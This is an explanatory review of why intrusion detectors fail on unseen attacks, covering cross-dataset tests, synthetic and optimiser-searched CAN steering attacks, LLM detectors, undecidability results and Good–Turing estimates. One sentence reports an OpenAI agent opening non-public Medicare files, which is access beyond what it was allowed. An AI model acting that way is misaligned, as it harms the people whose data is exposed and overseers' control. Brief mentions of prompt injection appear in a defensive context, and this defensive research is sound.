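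The remaining two detectors, CANet and CANShield, rebuild the signals inside the messages and flag large errors. Koltai and colleagues tested them on attacks that modify messages, including masquerade attacks. Both scored about 91% on SynCAN, a synthetic dataset. On ROAD, recorded from a real vehicle on a test stand, CANShield fell to 76.2% and CANet to 69.7%. On CrySyS, also from a real vehicle, they scored 58.8% and 66.0%. None of the CANet versions the researchers tried in their search of other settings caught more than 16.9% of the CrySyS attacks. The researchers suspect that SynCAN's few, similar signals make detection too easy.

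Results also varied by type of attack. AssocRules had an F1 score of 86.1% on floods and MBA-OCSVM had 94.2%, but no detector exceeded 13.5% on suspension attacks. MBA-OCSVM scored 90.4% on messages injected under a chosen identifier but only 33.8% on manipulated signals. The lower score is expected because MBA-OCSVM does not examine the data in the messages.

F1 scores can be misleading because they depend on how common attacks are in the test. AssocRules had an F1 score of 79.6% on OTIDS even though its balanced accuracy was 50.0%. A detector that raised an alarm on every record would get the same scores if about 66% of the records were attacks. Grouping messages can make attacks that common. Koltai and colleagues counted a one-second window of about 1,600 messages as an attack if it contained even one malicious message.

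The study calls its comparison "cross-dataset", but the detectors appear to have learned from each dataset's own benign traffic. It therefore tests whether a method works on another vehicle after retraining, not whether a detector trained on one car works on another, which would probably be harder. For detectors that output a score, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1. An operator without labelled attacks could not do that, so performance in service could be worse.

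### From one industrial network to another

A stricter test is to run a detector on another network without retraining it. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) used the Edge-IIoTset dataset to train four models small enough for industrial devices. They then tested the models on Gotham, which has traffic from 104 connected devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed.

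The three datasets have few features in common, so the researchers reduced each record to 16 values. These gave the protocol, four TCP markers and broad categories for the source and destination ports (the numbers that direct traffic to a program). With these values, every model had an F1 score of about 0.97 on the network it was trained on. The scores fell to 0.18–0.28 on Gotham and 0.09–0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

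A low F1 score can come from missed attacks or from false alarms. The published figures are enough to work out which:

false-positive rate = detection rate × a × (1/precision − 1) / (1 − a)

Here a is the share of records that are attacks, 10.6% on Gotham and 7.3% on WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The decision tree has a detection rate of 0.976 and a precision of 0.072 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, so its false-positive rate is about 0.99. The table shows the same calculation for the decision tree and the LSTM, a neural network that processes a record as a sequence.

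| Test network | Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset (training network) | Decision tree | 95% | 0.7% |
| Edge-IIoTset (training network) | LSTM | 95% | 0.7% |
| Gotham | Decision tree | 57% | 56% |
| Gotham | LSTM | 61% | 34% |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | Decision tree | 98% | 99% |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | LSTM | 67% | 99% |

On Gotham, the decision tree did about as well as random guessing. On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, it caught nearly every attack, but only because it raised an alarm on nearly everything, so its detection rate alone could have made the result look excellent.

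Hakim and colleagues traced much of the failure to the port categories. They had replaced port numbers with broad categories so that the models would not memorise exact ports, but the models relied on the categories instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The lack of TCP markers in WUSTL-IIoT-2021 may be another cause. The researchers filled those four features with zeros and did not test how much that affected the results.

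They also claim that testing on equal numbers of attack and benign records can change which network looks harder. But the precision, detection rate and accuracy they report imply that attacks made up about 10% of the "balanced" Gotham sample and 37% of the WUSTL-IIoT-2021 one, rather than half. This would explain why the Gotham scores hardly changed between the two tests. The underlying point is still correct, because a larger share of attacks raises precision and therefore the F1 score.

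Labelled traffic from the new network helped some models. The LSTM's F1 score rose to 0.585 with 2,961 labelled Gotham records but fell to 0.429 with 14,805. The decision tree improved only with the larger sample, and a small convolutional network did not improve with either.

### Other supervised and unsupervised models

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, tested how well three supervised models trained on UNSW-NB15 worked on TON_IoT, a dataset from connected devices, and vice versa. The random forest had an accuracy of 95.1% when they trained and tested it on UNSW-NB15, and 99.8% when they did both on TON_IoT. Its accuracy fell to 38.1% when they trained it on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on TON_IoT, and to 39.5% when they swapped the datasets.

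The paper's abstract gives "below 40% accuracy" for both directions between UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, but logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to make its decision, had an accuracy of 77.8% on TON_IoT after training on UNSW-NB15. The model had flagged virtually every record as an attack. About 78% of the records were attacks, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored about the same.

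The random forest did worse than chance in that direction, flagging 38% of the attacks and about 62% of the benign records. Something it had learned from UNSW-NB15 led to wrong classifications in TON_IoT. Data preparation may be part of the cause. Hossain and colleagues converted protocol and service names into numbers but do not say whether a name received the same number in both datasets. They also used all the features when testing within each dataset but only seven when testing across datasets, so part of the fall may come from the missing features. Hakim and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 16 features throughout.

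Unsupervised models, which learn without attack labels, have similar trouble. In *Fixing the Foundations*, Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2023) moved four of them between CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The same institute made both datasets, with similar attacks and the same flow software, so this was a fairly small change of environment. Even so, accuracy fell by 25.6% on average and AUROC by about 30%, leaving the models only slightly better than random guessing. The results come from a 2021 article, published before Liu and colleagues examined the errors in the 2018 data, so those errors may have contributed to the fall.

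### Would training on several datasets help?

Combining datasets is an obvious remedy if each covers only some attacks and one environment. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) proposed XeNIDS, a framework for testing detectors across several datasets. According to Hakim and colleagues' summary, the work showed that this can widen the range of attacks a detector covers without extra labelling, and can reveal risks that are not visible in a single dataset. For example, a company that has recorded only password guessing could use another organisation's recordings of flooding attacks.

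Combining datasets can also give a detector a new shortcut. If all the floods come from the other organisation and all the benign traffic comes from the company, the detector can separate them by recognising whose network each record came from. It would score very well on a random test split but might miss a flood on the company's own network. Including benign traffic from both organisations makes this shortcut less useful, and a test on a third network could reveal whether the detector still relies on it. Sharing recordings can fill gaps in one organisation's data, but it adds only attacks that someone has already recorded.

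### What records from service reveal

Results from detectors in everyday use would be better evidence than staged attacks, but few are public. Verkerken and colleagues consider tests on real traffic ideal, but explain that privacy and anonymisation make the data hard to obtain. They report that operators still rarely use anomaly-based detectors, as Sommer and Paxson found in 2010. Real attacks may also be harder to score. El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out that the evidence of an attack can be spread across many flows and machines over days, while most learned detectors judge one flow at a time.

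Interviews with analysts suggest that many false alarms depend on the local environment. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed staff of security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alarms. The staff attributed most false alarms to events that matched the alarm's conditions but were legitimate in that organisation. A benchmark from another network cannot contain the local knowledge needed to recognise such events. The study recorded staff perceptions and did not measure the false-positive rate.

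There is some evidence that new attacks can go unnoticed for months. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers for files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether any had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure.

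That figure is now old, and it measures how long attackers used a flaw before it became public, not how long an intruder remained on a particular machine. It also excludes attacks that were still unknown at the time of the study. For most of the 18 flaws, the first evidence of a zero-day attack came from a later search of old records, not from an alarm during the attack.

Companies can also be slow to discover intrusions by their own software. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, and OpenAI learned of it in August. We cannot tell from the delay alone whether a detector missed the activity, nobody followed up an alarm, or no detector was in place.

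Incident records rarely show whether benchmark results hold in service, because they seldom include whether a learned detector was running. To be useful as evidence, a record would have to include the data available to each detector, the threshold it used and whether it raised an alarm before anyone noticed the attack. Investigators would also need the number of false alarms over the same period, since a detector that flagged everything would have flagged the attack too.

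## Can synthetic attacks, retraining or language models supply the missing examples?

If a detector misses an attack because its training data contains nothing similar, its developers can try to fill the gap by generating artificial attacks, retraining the detector whenever a new attack is discovered, or using a language model, which has learned about many attacks from text.

### Generating attacks from recorded ones

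The simplest generators alter recorded attacks slightly, which says little about new families, as Zaro's robustness tests showed. Another method blends two records, a and b:

new record = λ × a + (1 − λ) × b

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* used this formula to blend flows from different attack families, with λ chosen at random between 0.3 and 0.7. Each value in a blend lies between the two values it was made from. The invented vehicle's recorded floods all had command values from 0 to 63, so no blend of them can contain the harmful value 200.

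Blending attacks from different families produces examples that differ more from the recorded ones. Suppose the recordings also included a forged command with value 250, sent 100 times a second. Blending it equally with a flood of 2,000 messages a second and command value 30 gives 1,050 messages a second and command value 140. Nobody has recorded that combination, but it might not do any harm.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other to produce artificial records. The generator turns random numbers into records, and in one common version a critic scores how real each record looks. The critic learns to give recorded data higher scores than artificial data, while the generator learns to raise the scores of its output. This process does not reward the generator for producing an attack that nobody has recorded. A record of such an attack would probably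 score badly because it would not look like the recorded data.

*GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (Mu, Shi and Dogan, 2026) keeps the generated records even closer to known traffic. It trains an autoencoder on real records and penalises the generator when the autoencoder reconstructs an artificial record poorly. This makes training more stable and the records more realistic, but it also makes the generator less likely to produce records unlike known traffic.

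Adding the artificial records to the training data of five detectors, with one attack type left out at a time, raised AUROC on the unseen types by an average of 3.9% across three datasets. Detection at a false-positive rate of 5% rose by 4.8%. These gains are useful, and may arise because more variety around the known attacks helps a detector catch similar ones. But they are small compared with the average losses of 24 to 77 percentage points in Zaro's held-out-family tests, and the detection gain was measured at a false-positive rate five times Zaro's.

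Synthetic data seems better suited to known attacks with few recorded examples than to unseen attacks. *Latent Diffusion for Internet of Things Attack Data Generation in Intrusion Detection* (2026) used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records. Detection improved most for the rarest attack families. The synthetic records generally fell in the same regions as the real ones, and the experiments did not test unseen attack mechanisms.

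The usual quality measures also favour synthetic data that imitates real data. Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026), in *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification*, judge synthetic data partly by how statistically similar it is to real data and how hard the two are to tell apart. If a generator did invent a new attack family, it would score badly on both measures.

Engineers can avoid this dependence on recordings by programming attacks. In *Attack Data Generation Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Sensors*, Lauinger, Finkenzeller and colleagues built software that adds, changes or removes sensor values. In one test, it shifted a simulated car's satellite-based position by a constant amount, and the car left its planned path. Someone still has to think of each attack, and the team states that it does not explore the space of possible attacks.

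### Searching for one detector's weak spot

A program can search for the attacks that a particular detector handles worst, instead of imitating old ones. In *Generation of Tailored and Confined Datasets for IDS Evaluation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hutzelmann, Mauksch and colleagues tried this on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. Their attacker falsifies the steering angle reported over the CAN bus. The system then corrects a nonexistent error and steers the car out of its lane.

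The researchers described the attack with a few adjustable values, including the car's speed, the starting time, the size of the false angle (up to 120°) and the pattern of forged messages. An optimiser chose a combination, ran it for about 30 seconds on a simulator connected to real hardware, and used the result to choose the next one. To find undetected attacks, it looked for the lowest score under these rules:

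| Result of the attack | Score |
|---|---|
| The car stays safe | 10,000 + remaining safety margin |
| The car leaves its lane, but the detector raises an alarm | 100 + detector's suspicion score |
| The car leaves its lane without an alarm | Seconds until it leaves the lane |

The large constants make the optimiser search first for an attack that works, then for one that stays below the alarm threshold, and finally for the fastest of those. Hutzelmann and colleagues also searched for false alarms, clear detections and other cases. Together, the 22 searches, each with 1,000 simulated drives, took about a month.

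The researchers tested two detectors trained only on benign traffic. One predicts the next message from the previous 20 and flags large errors. The other checks how varied the message identifiers are in each half-second. Without a detector, false angles above 46° forced the car out of its lane in about four seconds. The prediction-based detector caught angles of around 100° within 0.36 seconds but missed some smaller ones that were still dangerous, the worst being 69°. After the researchers changed its settings, it caught the 69° attack, but a new search found another angle that it missed.

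The search found no undetected attack against the other detector, but it tried only extra injected messages, which that detector is best at detecting because they change the mix of identifiers. The researchers also found an attack that neither detector caught, in which the attacker keeps sending messages at the normal rate but freezes the steering angle. The searches covered false changes to the angle, not frozen values.

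A search can therefore produce dangerous examples that no dataset contains, but only within the kinds of attack that engineers have specified. Hutzelmann and colleagues listed 96 combinations of attack and driving situation, and estimated that searching them all would take years of running time. They also had to rebuild both detectors because the original code was not public, so the originals may have different weaknesses.

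The cases found for one detector were of little use for testing the other. Hutzelmann concluded in a later dissertation, *A Holistic Methodology for Quality Assessment of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), that any judgement of a detector's quality depends on the protected system and the attacks considered.

### How long does retraining leave a system exposed?

Retraining can add real examples of a new attack, but only after defenders have found some. The hypothetical timeline below starts when an attacker first uses a new method against a company.

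| Step | Time taken | Finished on |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | 20 days | Day 20 |
| Find and label its records | 5 days | Day 25 |
| Retrain the detector | 1 day | Day 26 |
| Test and deploy the new version | 4 days | Day 30 |

Faster computers would hardly help this company. If retraining took an hour, the detector would still miss the attack for about 29 days. Even if every step after noticing the attack were instant, the exposure would last 20 days. Noticing is hard to speed up because the detector that should raise the alarm misses the attack. It may also take longer than 20 days, since the search by Bilge and Dumitraş suggests that new attacks can go unnoticed for months.

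Some systems try to notice sooner by looking for concept drift, a change over time in the data or in what it indicates. In *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), a drift detector called DriftXpert had an average recall of 84% when only a small part of the traffic had changed, but an average precision of 50%. If these averages weight the changed and unchanged groups equally, as is usual, hardly any of the flagged records had changed. With an accuracy of 81%, the system would then have flagged nearly a fifth of the traffic. Analysts would label fewer records than if they checked everything, but most of that work would be wasted.

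Legitimate activity can also cause drift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that new legitimate behaviour keeps appearing on a network, and that attackers change tactics because security teams track them.

According to *Trident* (2026), the main method for keeping malware detectors current is to have experts label selected new samples and then retrain. This works but is slow and expensive. *ADAPT* (2025) instead uses the detector's own predictions as labels, known as pseudo-labels. The theory it cites assumes gradual change, but a new attack family may appear abruptly. If the detector classifies the new attack as benign, retraining on that label could make the mistake more persistent. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a malware detector that got worse as it retrained on its own unverified labels.

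Prompt, correct labels do not guarantee a good update either. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a study of retraining in general, removing the delay before labels arrived improved results on some data streams but made them much worse on another. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) found that retraining on flagged traffic helped but did not fully restore performance, because the flagged samples did not represent the new traffic well. That study identified devices rather than attacks, but the first few records of a new attack could also be unrepresentative.

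Retraining a detector on new examples can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses its ability to recognise old ones. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) describes continual learning methods, which aim to train a detector on new attacks while preserving what it learned earlier. The company therefore has good reason to spend several days testing the new version on old attacks and current benign traffic before deploying it.

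### The first victim and the later ones

Retraining cannot protect the first victim of a new attack unless defenders find the method beforehand, for instance because the attacker tries it on a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attacks. Otherwise, the attack on that victim provides the first example to train on.

Other organisations can benefit if the first victim shares its labelled records. Suppose the attacker in the timeline reaches one new organisation a week, ten in all, starting on day 0. If each organisation has to discover the attack alone and takes as long as the first, each is exposed for 30 days. If the first victim shares its records on day 25, and the others need five days to retrain, test and deploy, all ten have the update on day 30. The attacker reaches the fifth organisation on day 28, so it is exposed for two days, and the last five have the update before the attacker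 arrives.

This assumes that examples from one network work on another, which the cross-dataset tests give good reason to doubt, so each organisation would need to check the new detector against its own traffic. The attacker may also change methods in the meantime. *Trident* cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, so some attackers can check whether an update detects their malware.

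### Detectors that have read about attacks

A random forest trained on floods has no information about harmful commands, but a language model may have learned about them from security manuals, research papers and vulnerability reports. The earlier claim that a detector has information only about the attacks in its dataset therefore needs restating for language models, because their training data includes this text as well as any traffic records. An attack missing from the traffic records may still be described in the text.

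In the vehicle example, a language model trained on text about forged commands might check command values as well as message rates. It would still need the manufacturer's confidential message definitions to identify which values are harmful in that car.

*GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) uses a language model to write detection rules rather than to judge traffic. Before language models, the Honeycomb system, which the paper cites, created rules automatically from strings that recurred in traffic to a honeypot. GenTI also draws on about 150,000 network detection rules, 50,000 rules for recognising malicious files, and shared threat reports. An analyst describes the suspected attack and supplies samples of its contents. The model drafts a rule, and the system tests it on attack and benign traffic, returns it for revision, and checks it for errors in syntax and logic and for false alarms.

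Hadi and colleagues report that the base model detected about 45% of unseen attacks and the full system detected 87.4% (88.4% elsewhere in the paper), while the false-positive rate fell from 8.5% to 2.3%. The improvement is large either way, but GenTI needs an analyst's description and attack samples before it can write a rule. It could shorten the work after someone notices an attack, but it does not remove the delay before that.

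It is also unclear whether the test attacks were really unseen. The test traffic came from a public website about malware, and Hadi and colleagues don't give the dates of the recordings or report checking them against the model's training text. They also don't say whether the samples supplied to the model came from the same attacks as the test traffic. If so, the system had an example of every attack it was supposed to detect without one. A false-positive rate of 2.3% could also be too high for a busy network where attacks are rare.

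### Known and novel attacks in NSL-KDD

*Jev-IDS*, by Severo, Quincozes and Dias, uses a model to classify each flow directly. Jev is a commercial model, launched in September 2026, that returns probabilities for set questions instead of writing text. The researchers gave it each flow's feature names and values, descriptions of five traffic categories and, in some tests, labelled examples. They compared it with Gemini 3.6 Flash, a language model given the same information, and with two conventional detectors.

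The test used 874 benign flows and the NSL-KDD attack flows described earlier. Novel attack types are those absent from the training data. The table shows percentages, and the false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. "Five examples" means one from each category, and those results are averages over three random selections.

| Detector | Labelled data | Known attack types detected | Novel attack types detected | False-positive rate |
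|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | None | 66.5 | 62.2 | 2.4 |
| Jev | Five examples | 79.0 | 74.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | 84.2 | 68.7 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Five examples | 86.6 | 71.3 | 6.6 |
| Random forest | Five examples | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87 |
| Random forest | Full training set | 76.4 | 26.3 | 2.4 |
| Isolation forest | Benign flows only | 64.3 | 57.3 | 2.1 |

The random forest with five examples caught every attack because it flagged nearly all traffic. The fairest comparison is between detectors with similar false-positive rates. Jev without examples caught 62.2% of the novel types, while the fully trained random forest caught only 26.3%. But the isolation forest, which learned only from benign flows, caught 57.3% with slightly fewer false alarms. Most of Jev's advantage over the random forest may therefore have little to do with knowledge of attacks.

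Jev did worse than its average on novel attacks that give an outsider access to a machine. It caught between 15% and 26% of these when it had examples, and Gemini caught at most 7%. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 83.8% of novel attacks, comes from a pilot with only 300 flows.

Jev cost an estimated $74 per million flows with five examples, compared with $1,651 for Gemini. Jev took about 0.3 seconds per flow, so Severo and colleagues suggest using it for second opinions on selected traffic rather than for checking every packet as it passes.

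### Were the "unseen" attacks in the training text?

NSL-KDD dates from 2009, and its recordings are even older. Anyone can download it, and many papers describe its attacks. The training data for the models in *Jev-IDS* could therefore have included both the attacks and the labelled test records. Severo and colleagues withheld the attack names, but a model might still recognise the dataset from its feature names and traffic categories, and they did not check for this.

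*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) defines data contamination as the accidental inclusion of test samples in a model's training text, and reports that it can greatly distort scores. If a model has memorised the test records and their labels, its score is little evidence that it can detect attacks. A model that has only read a description of the attack has genuine knowledge that could help in service, but its score still doesn't show how it would handle an attack nobody has described.

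Gemini was given no labelled flows, so such examples cannot explain why it caught 84.2% of the known attack types but 68.7% of the novel ones. The novel types may be harder to detect, as the isolation forest's smaller gap suggests, or Gemini's training data may have covered the known types more fully.

The problem also affects detectors for attacks on language models. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of such detectors, states that their training data almost certainly includes the popular public attack datasets. It lists as future work tests on attacks created after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends.

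*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) is one of two related studies that used training cutoff dates. It tested models with cutoffs in October and December 2023 on attack benchmarks released from February 2024 onwards. The models are therefore unlikely to have seen those benchmarks, but they may have seen the techniques, which can be older than the benchmarks.

*PentestEval* (2025) tested how well language models carry out authorised attacks on computer systems. The models did not perform consistently better on tasks based on vulnerabilities published before their training cutoffs than on tasks based on later or undisclosed ones. This is some evidence that prior exposure matters less than one might fear, but it may not apply to labelling network flows. Carrying out an attack takes many steps, whereas a model could label a flow from a well-known dataset by recalling it.

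Neither study measured how well a language model detects network attacks published after its training cutoff. A direct test would need new recordings of attacks published before and after the cutoff, made on the same network with the same benign traffic. It would also need a detector trained only on benign traffic, to show whether the later attacks were harder to detect in general. Even then, a newly published attack might exploit a new flaw but otherwise behave like attacks described many times in the model's training data.

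## Can all possible attacks be listed or counted?

If someone could list every possible attack, developers could train a detector on all of them and assessors could test a device against them. The usual objection is that the number of possible attacks is unlimited. "Attacks" here could mean the messages an attacker might send, the programs they might write or the kinds of attack that might exist, and the objection has different consequences in each case.

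### Possible messages

A full-length CAN frame, with its 11-bit identifier and eight bytes of data, can take 2¹¹ × 2⁶⁴ = 2⁷⁵ values, or about 3.8 × 10²², and shorter frames add another 0.4%. At 2,000 full-length frames a second, the number of different sequences possible in one second has more than 45,000 digits. The total number of possible sequences has no upper limit, because an attacker can keep sending for as long as they like.

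These numbers count possible traffic, not attacks, and they are a poor guide to how hard detection is. Most of the frames would do nothing, because control units ignore identifiers they don't use. A single rule can also reject an enormous number of frames. In the invented vehicle, legitimate command values run from 0 to 63. If the command takes up one of the eight bytes, a rule that rejects the other 192 values covers about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ payloads. On the other hand, a car might accept only one unlock message, and that message could still be dangerous at the wrong moment.

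The same is true of malicious software. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, describes a virus that can insert random statements between its instructions whenever it copies itself. The copies can differ in endless ways but all spread by the same method. Rudd and colleagues explain that real malware also changes its code with each generation while keeping its function. Nobody could write a signature for every copy, but a detector that could determine what a program does would need only one description for all of them.

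### Possible programs

Cohen proved that no such detector can be right about every program. He defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, which may be altered. His argument starts by supposing that someone has written a perfect detector, D, which examines any program and always gives the correct answer. An attacker can then write a program, CV, that uses D as follows:

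1. CV runs D on CV's own code.
2. If the answer is "virus", CV infects nothing.
3. If the answer is "not a virus", CV infects another program.

The program CV spreads exactly when the detector D classifies it as "not a virus", so either answer D gives is wrong. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. More training data or faster computers would not help, because the argument assumes nothing about how D works.

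Journault, Lafourcade and colleagues point out that the proof closely resembles Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property that some programs have and others lack, if it depends only on what the programs compute. Whether a program ever orders a valve to open is one such property, if commands count as output. Rice's theorem doesn't cover Cohen's definition, which needs a separate proof because whether a program copies itself depends on its own text as well as its output.

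A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists other undecidable problems, including detecting trigger-based behaviour. For example, a tampered drone update might behave normally in every test and turn malicious on a certain date. No tool can correctly decide for every possible update whether it contains such a trigger.

These results concern a single procedure that must be right about all programs. They don't explain why a detector that examines network flows misses port scans, and it is still possible to catch a particular virus. One of Cohen's example viruses puts 1234567 in the first line of every program it infects, so a simple check can find it. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by changing the line to 123456.

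Cohen thought that for any given virus, some scheme could detect it. But Chess and White's *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) describes viruses that no algorithm can detect, even under a somewhat looser definition of detection. Such a virus can evolve to contain any detector built against it, and then do the opposite of what that detector predicts. Chess and White thought the result would have little immediate effect on real virus detection.

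A detector that accepts some errors also avoids the contradiction. A car that runs only programs signed by its manufacturer would block CV without analysing it, though it would also block harmless unsigned programs. A scanner can report "unknown" if it reaches no conclusion within a minute. Cohen considered raising an alarm when a program makes too many rare requests. He recognised that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, but thought that having to do so might at least slow the virus. The running sum in the water-tank example had a similar effect.

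Another option is to restrict the system. According to Cohen's 1984 abstract, protection is possible only in systems that share no information, that limit both sharing and how far information can travel from user to user, or that lack general interpretation of information. Cohen thought only limited sharing was of practical interest at the time. A simple sensor that treats every incoming message as a number, never as an instruction, comes close to the last kind.

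Real devices also have finite memory, so in principle a large enough computer could answer any question about their behaviour by checking every state. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, so engineers who want certainty usually have to prove something about a particular system instead. Evans (2017) similarly concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that these results should lead people to redefine the problem rather than give up.

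### Catalogues of known attacks

A defender might not need to list individual messages or programs if a limited number of kinds covered them all. The best-known attempt to catalogue such kinds is ATT&CK, by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) defines a tactic as a short-term goal, such as keeping access to a machine, and a technique as a means of achieving it. Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques.

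MITRE created the first version in 2013 and published it in 2015. The table shows how the catalogue for ordinary computer networks has grown. Its 2015 figures come from Strom and colleagues, the 2021 figures from release notes reproduced by the security company Palo Alto Networks, and the 2026 figures from MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April and the October edition.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
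|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 9 | 96 | None |
| October 2021 | 14 | 188 | 379 |
| April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |

Much of this growth comes from editing and wider coverage. The first version covered only Windows, and MITRE added macOS and Linux in 2017 and cloud services in 2019. MITRE's *Updates July 2020* (2020) lists "new" techniques that only combined existing entries or split off part of one. Between April and October 2026, the separate catalogue for industrial control systems went from 79 techniques to 78, and from 18 sub-techniques to 26. The number of entries therefore depends partly on how the editors divide the same behaviour.

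Other entries do reflect new technology. The October 2026 release added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model will read. No list from 2015 could usefully have included it, because hardly any software then took instructions from a language model. MITRE has a separate catalogue for attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, which had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to *Updates* (MITRE, 2025). MITRE has since started updating it monthly.

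Attackers' goals can also require new entries. Strom and colleagues expected goals to stay fairly stable, but the early catalogue dealt mainly with stealing information. In 2019, MITRE responded to ransomware, disk-wiping software and large traffic floods by adding a tactic called Impact, which covers attacks that damage or disrupt systems. The 1998 DARPA comparison had already included denial of service, so the date of an entry does not show when attackers began to use an attack.

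An entry can be removed and later restored. In October 2026, MITRE restored a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps. The technique had last appeared in version 11, which MITRE's *Version History* dates to 2022.

The catalogue is still useful for finding gaps in a defence, but MITRE doesn't claim that it is complete. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives public incident reports as the catalogue's main source, and Strom and colleagues say that organisations never publicly disclose most of the incidents they discover. A single technique can also cover methods that nobody has listed. For example, an intruder can look up a computer's network settings with ipconfig.exe or a PowerShell command, so a detector that watches only for ipconfig.exe covers only part of that technique.

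A list of attacks can be complete if its categories are very broad. Security specialists traditionally divide harm into loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and it is hard to think of an attack that causes none of these. But such a list gives a tester little idea of what to try. More specific categories are more useful for testing but more likely to leave gaps.

### The Good–Turing estimate

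Even without a complete list, a defender might be able to estimate how often attacks of unseen kinds will occur. The Good–Turing estimate does this using only the observations already collected. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) defines it as

estimated probability of an unseen kind = number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

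Suppose an organisation has recorded 200 attacks. They include 120 cases of password guessing, 50 port scans, 20 floods and 4 web attacks. The other six are each the only recorded attack from their family. The estimated probability that the next attack belongs to an unseen family is 6/200, or 3%.

The definition in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes it easier to see why this works. It compares each observation with all the others to see whether any is of the same kind. Six of the 200 attacks have no match. Each of those six would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199, so about 3% of future attacks should be new. The estimate doesn't show how many families are missing, because that 3% could come from one fairly common family or 300 rare ones.

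Software testers use the same method in fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's search for new species. A species could be a path that an input takes through the program's code. If a million inputs have been tried and 50 paths were each taken by only one input, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in a million.

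Testers can also use this to estimate the remaining risk. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has occurred so far, the estimate is an upper bound on the probability that the next generated input exposes one. This is because the first input to expose an error would count as a new discovery, and new discoveries are estimated to be rare.

The estimate assumes independent observations from the same source, but real attacks often come in campaigns. Suppose four campaigns produced all the password guessing in the example, three produced the port scans, one produced the floods and one the web attacks. Counting each of the six single attacks as a campaign gives 15 campaigns, and eight families occur in only one. The estimated probability that the next campaign uses an unseen family is then 8/15, or 53%, even though the records have not changed. *Just Wing It* (2024),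 which studies sequences where each observation depends on the previous one, notes that Good–Turing is known to work for such data only under restrictive conditions.

Rare attacks can also make the estimate unreliable. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), it is reliable in relative terms only under assumptions about how common the different kinds are. If every family in the records has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, however many families are still missing. The records also exclude any attack that nobody noticed, so a detector that always misses one family will never add that family to the count, even if attackers use it every day.

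### When the attacker chooses

The most serious problem is that an adaptive attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. Suppose the detector misses 5% of attacks from the families in the organisation's records and all attacks from unseen families. If future attacks resemble past ones, the expected share of missed attacks is

0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 100% = 7.85%

An attacker who knows of an unseen attack family can use it every time, and the detector will miss all of those attacks. The Good–Turing estimate of 3% does not limit how often this attacker uses that family.

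The attacker also needs only one attack that works. Suppose a program fails only when an eight-byte field contains one particular value. If a fuzzer fills the field at random, each input has about one chance in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of causing the failure. After a million inputs without a failure, the tester may correctly conclude that the next random input is very unlikely to cause one. But an attacker who reads the code can find the value and enter it. Similarly, a series of failed test attacks does not show that an attacker who deliberately looks for a weakness will fail.

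Good–Turing estimation could still be useful when attackers don't study their targets. Much hostile traffic comes from automated tools that try the same methods on many machines, and their past behaviour may be a fair guide to the near future. But the estimate can go out of date when the organisation improves its defences, because attackers whose usual methods stop working have a reason to change them.

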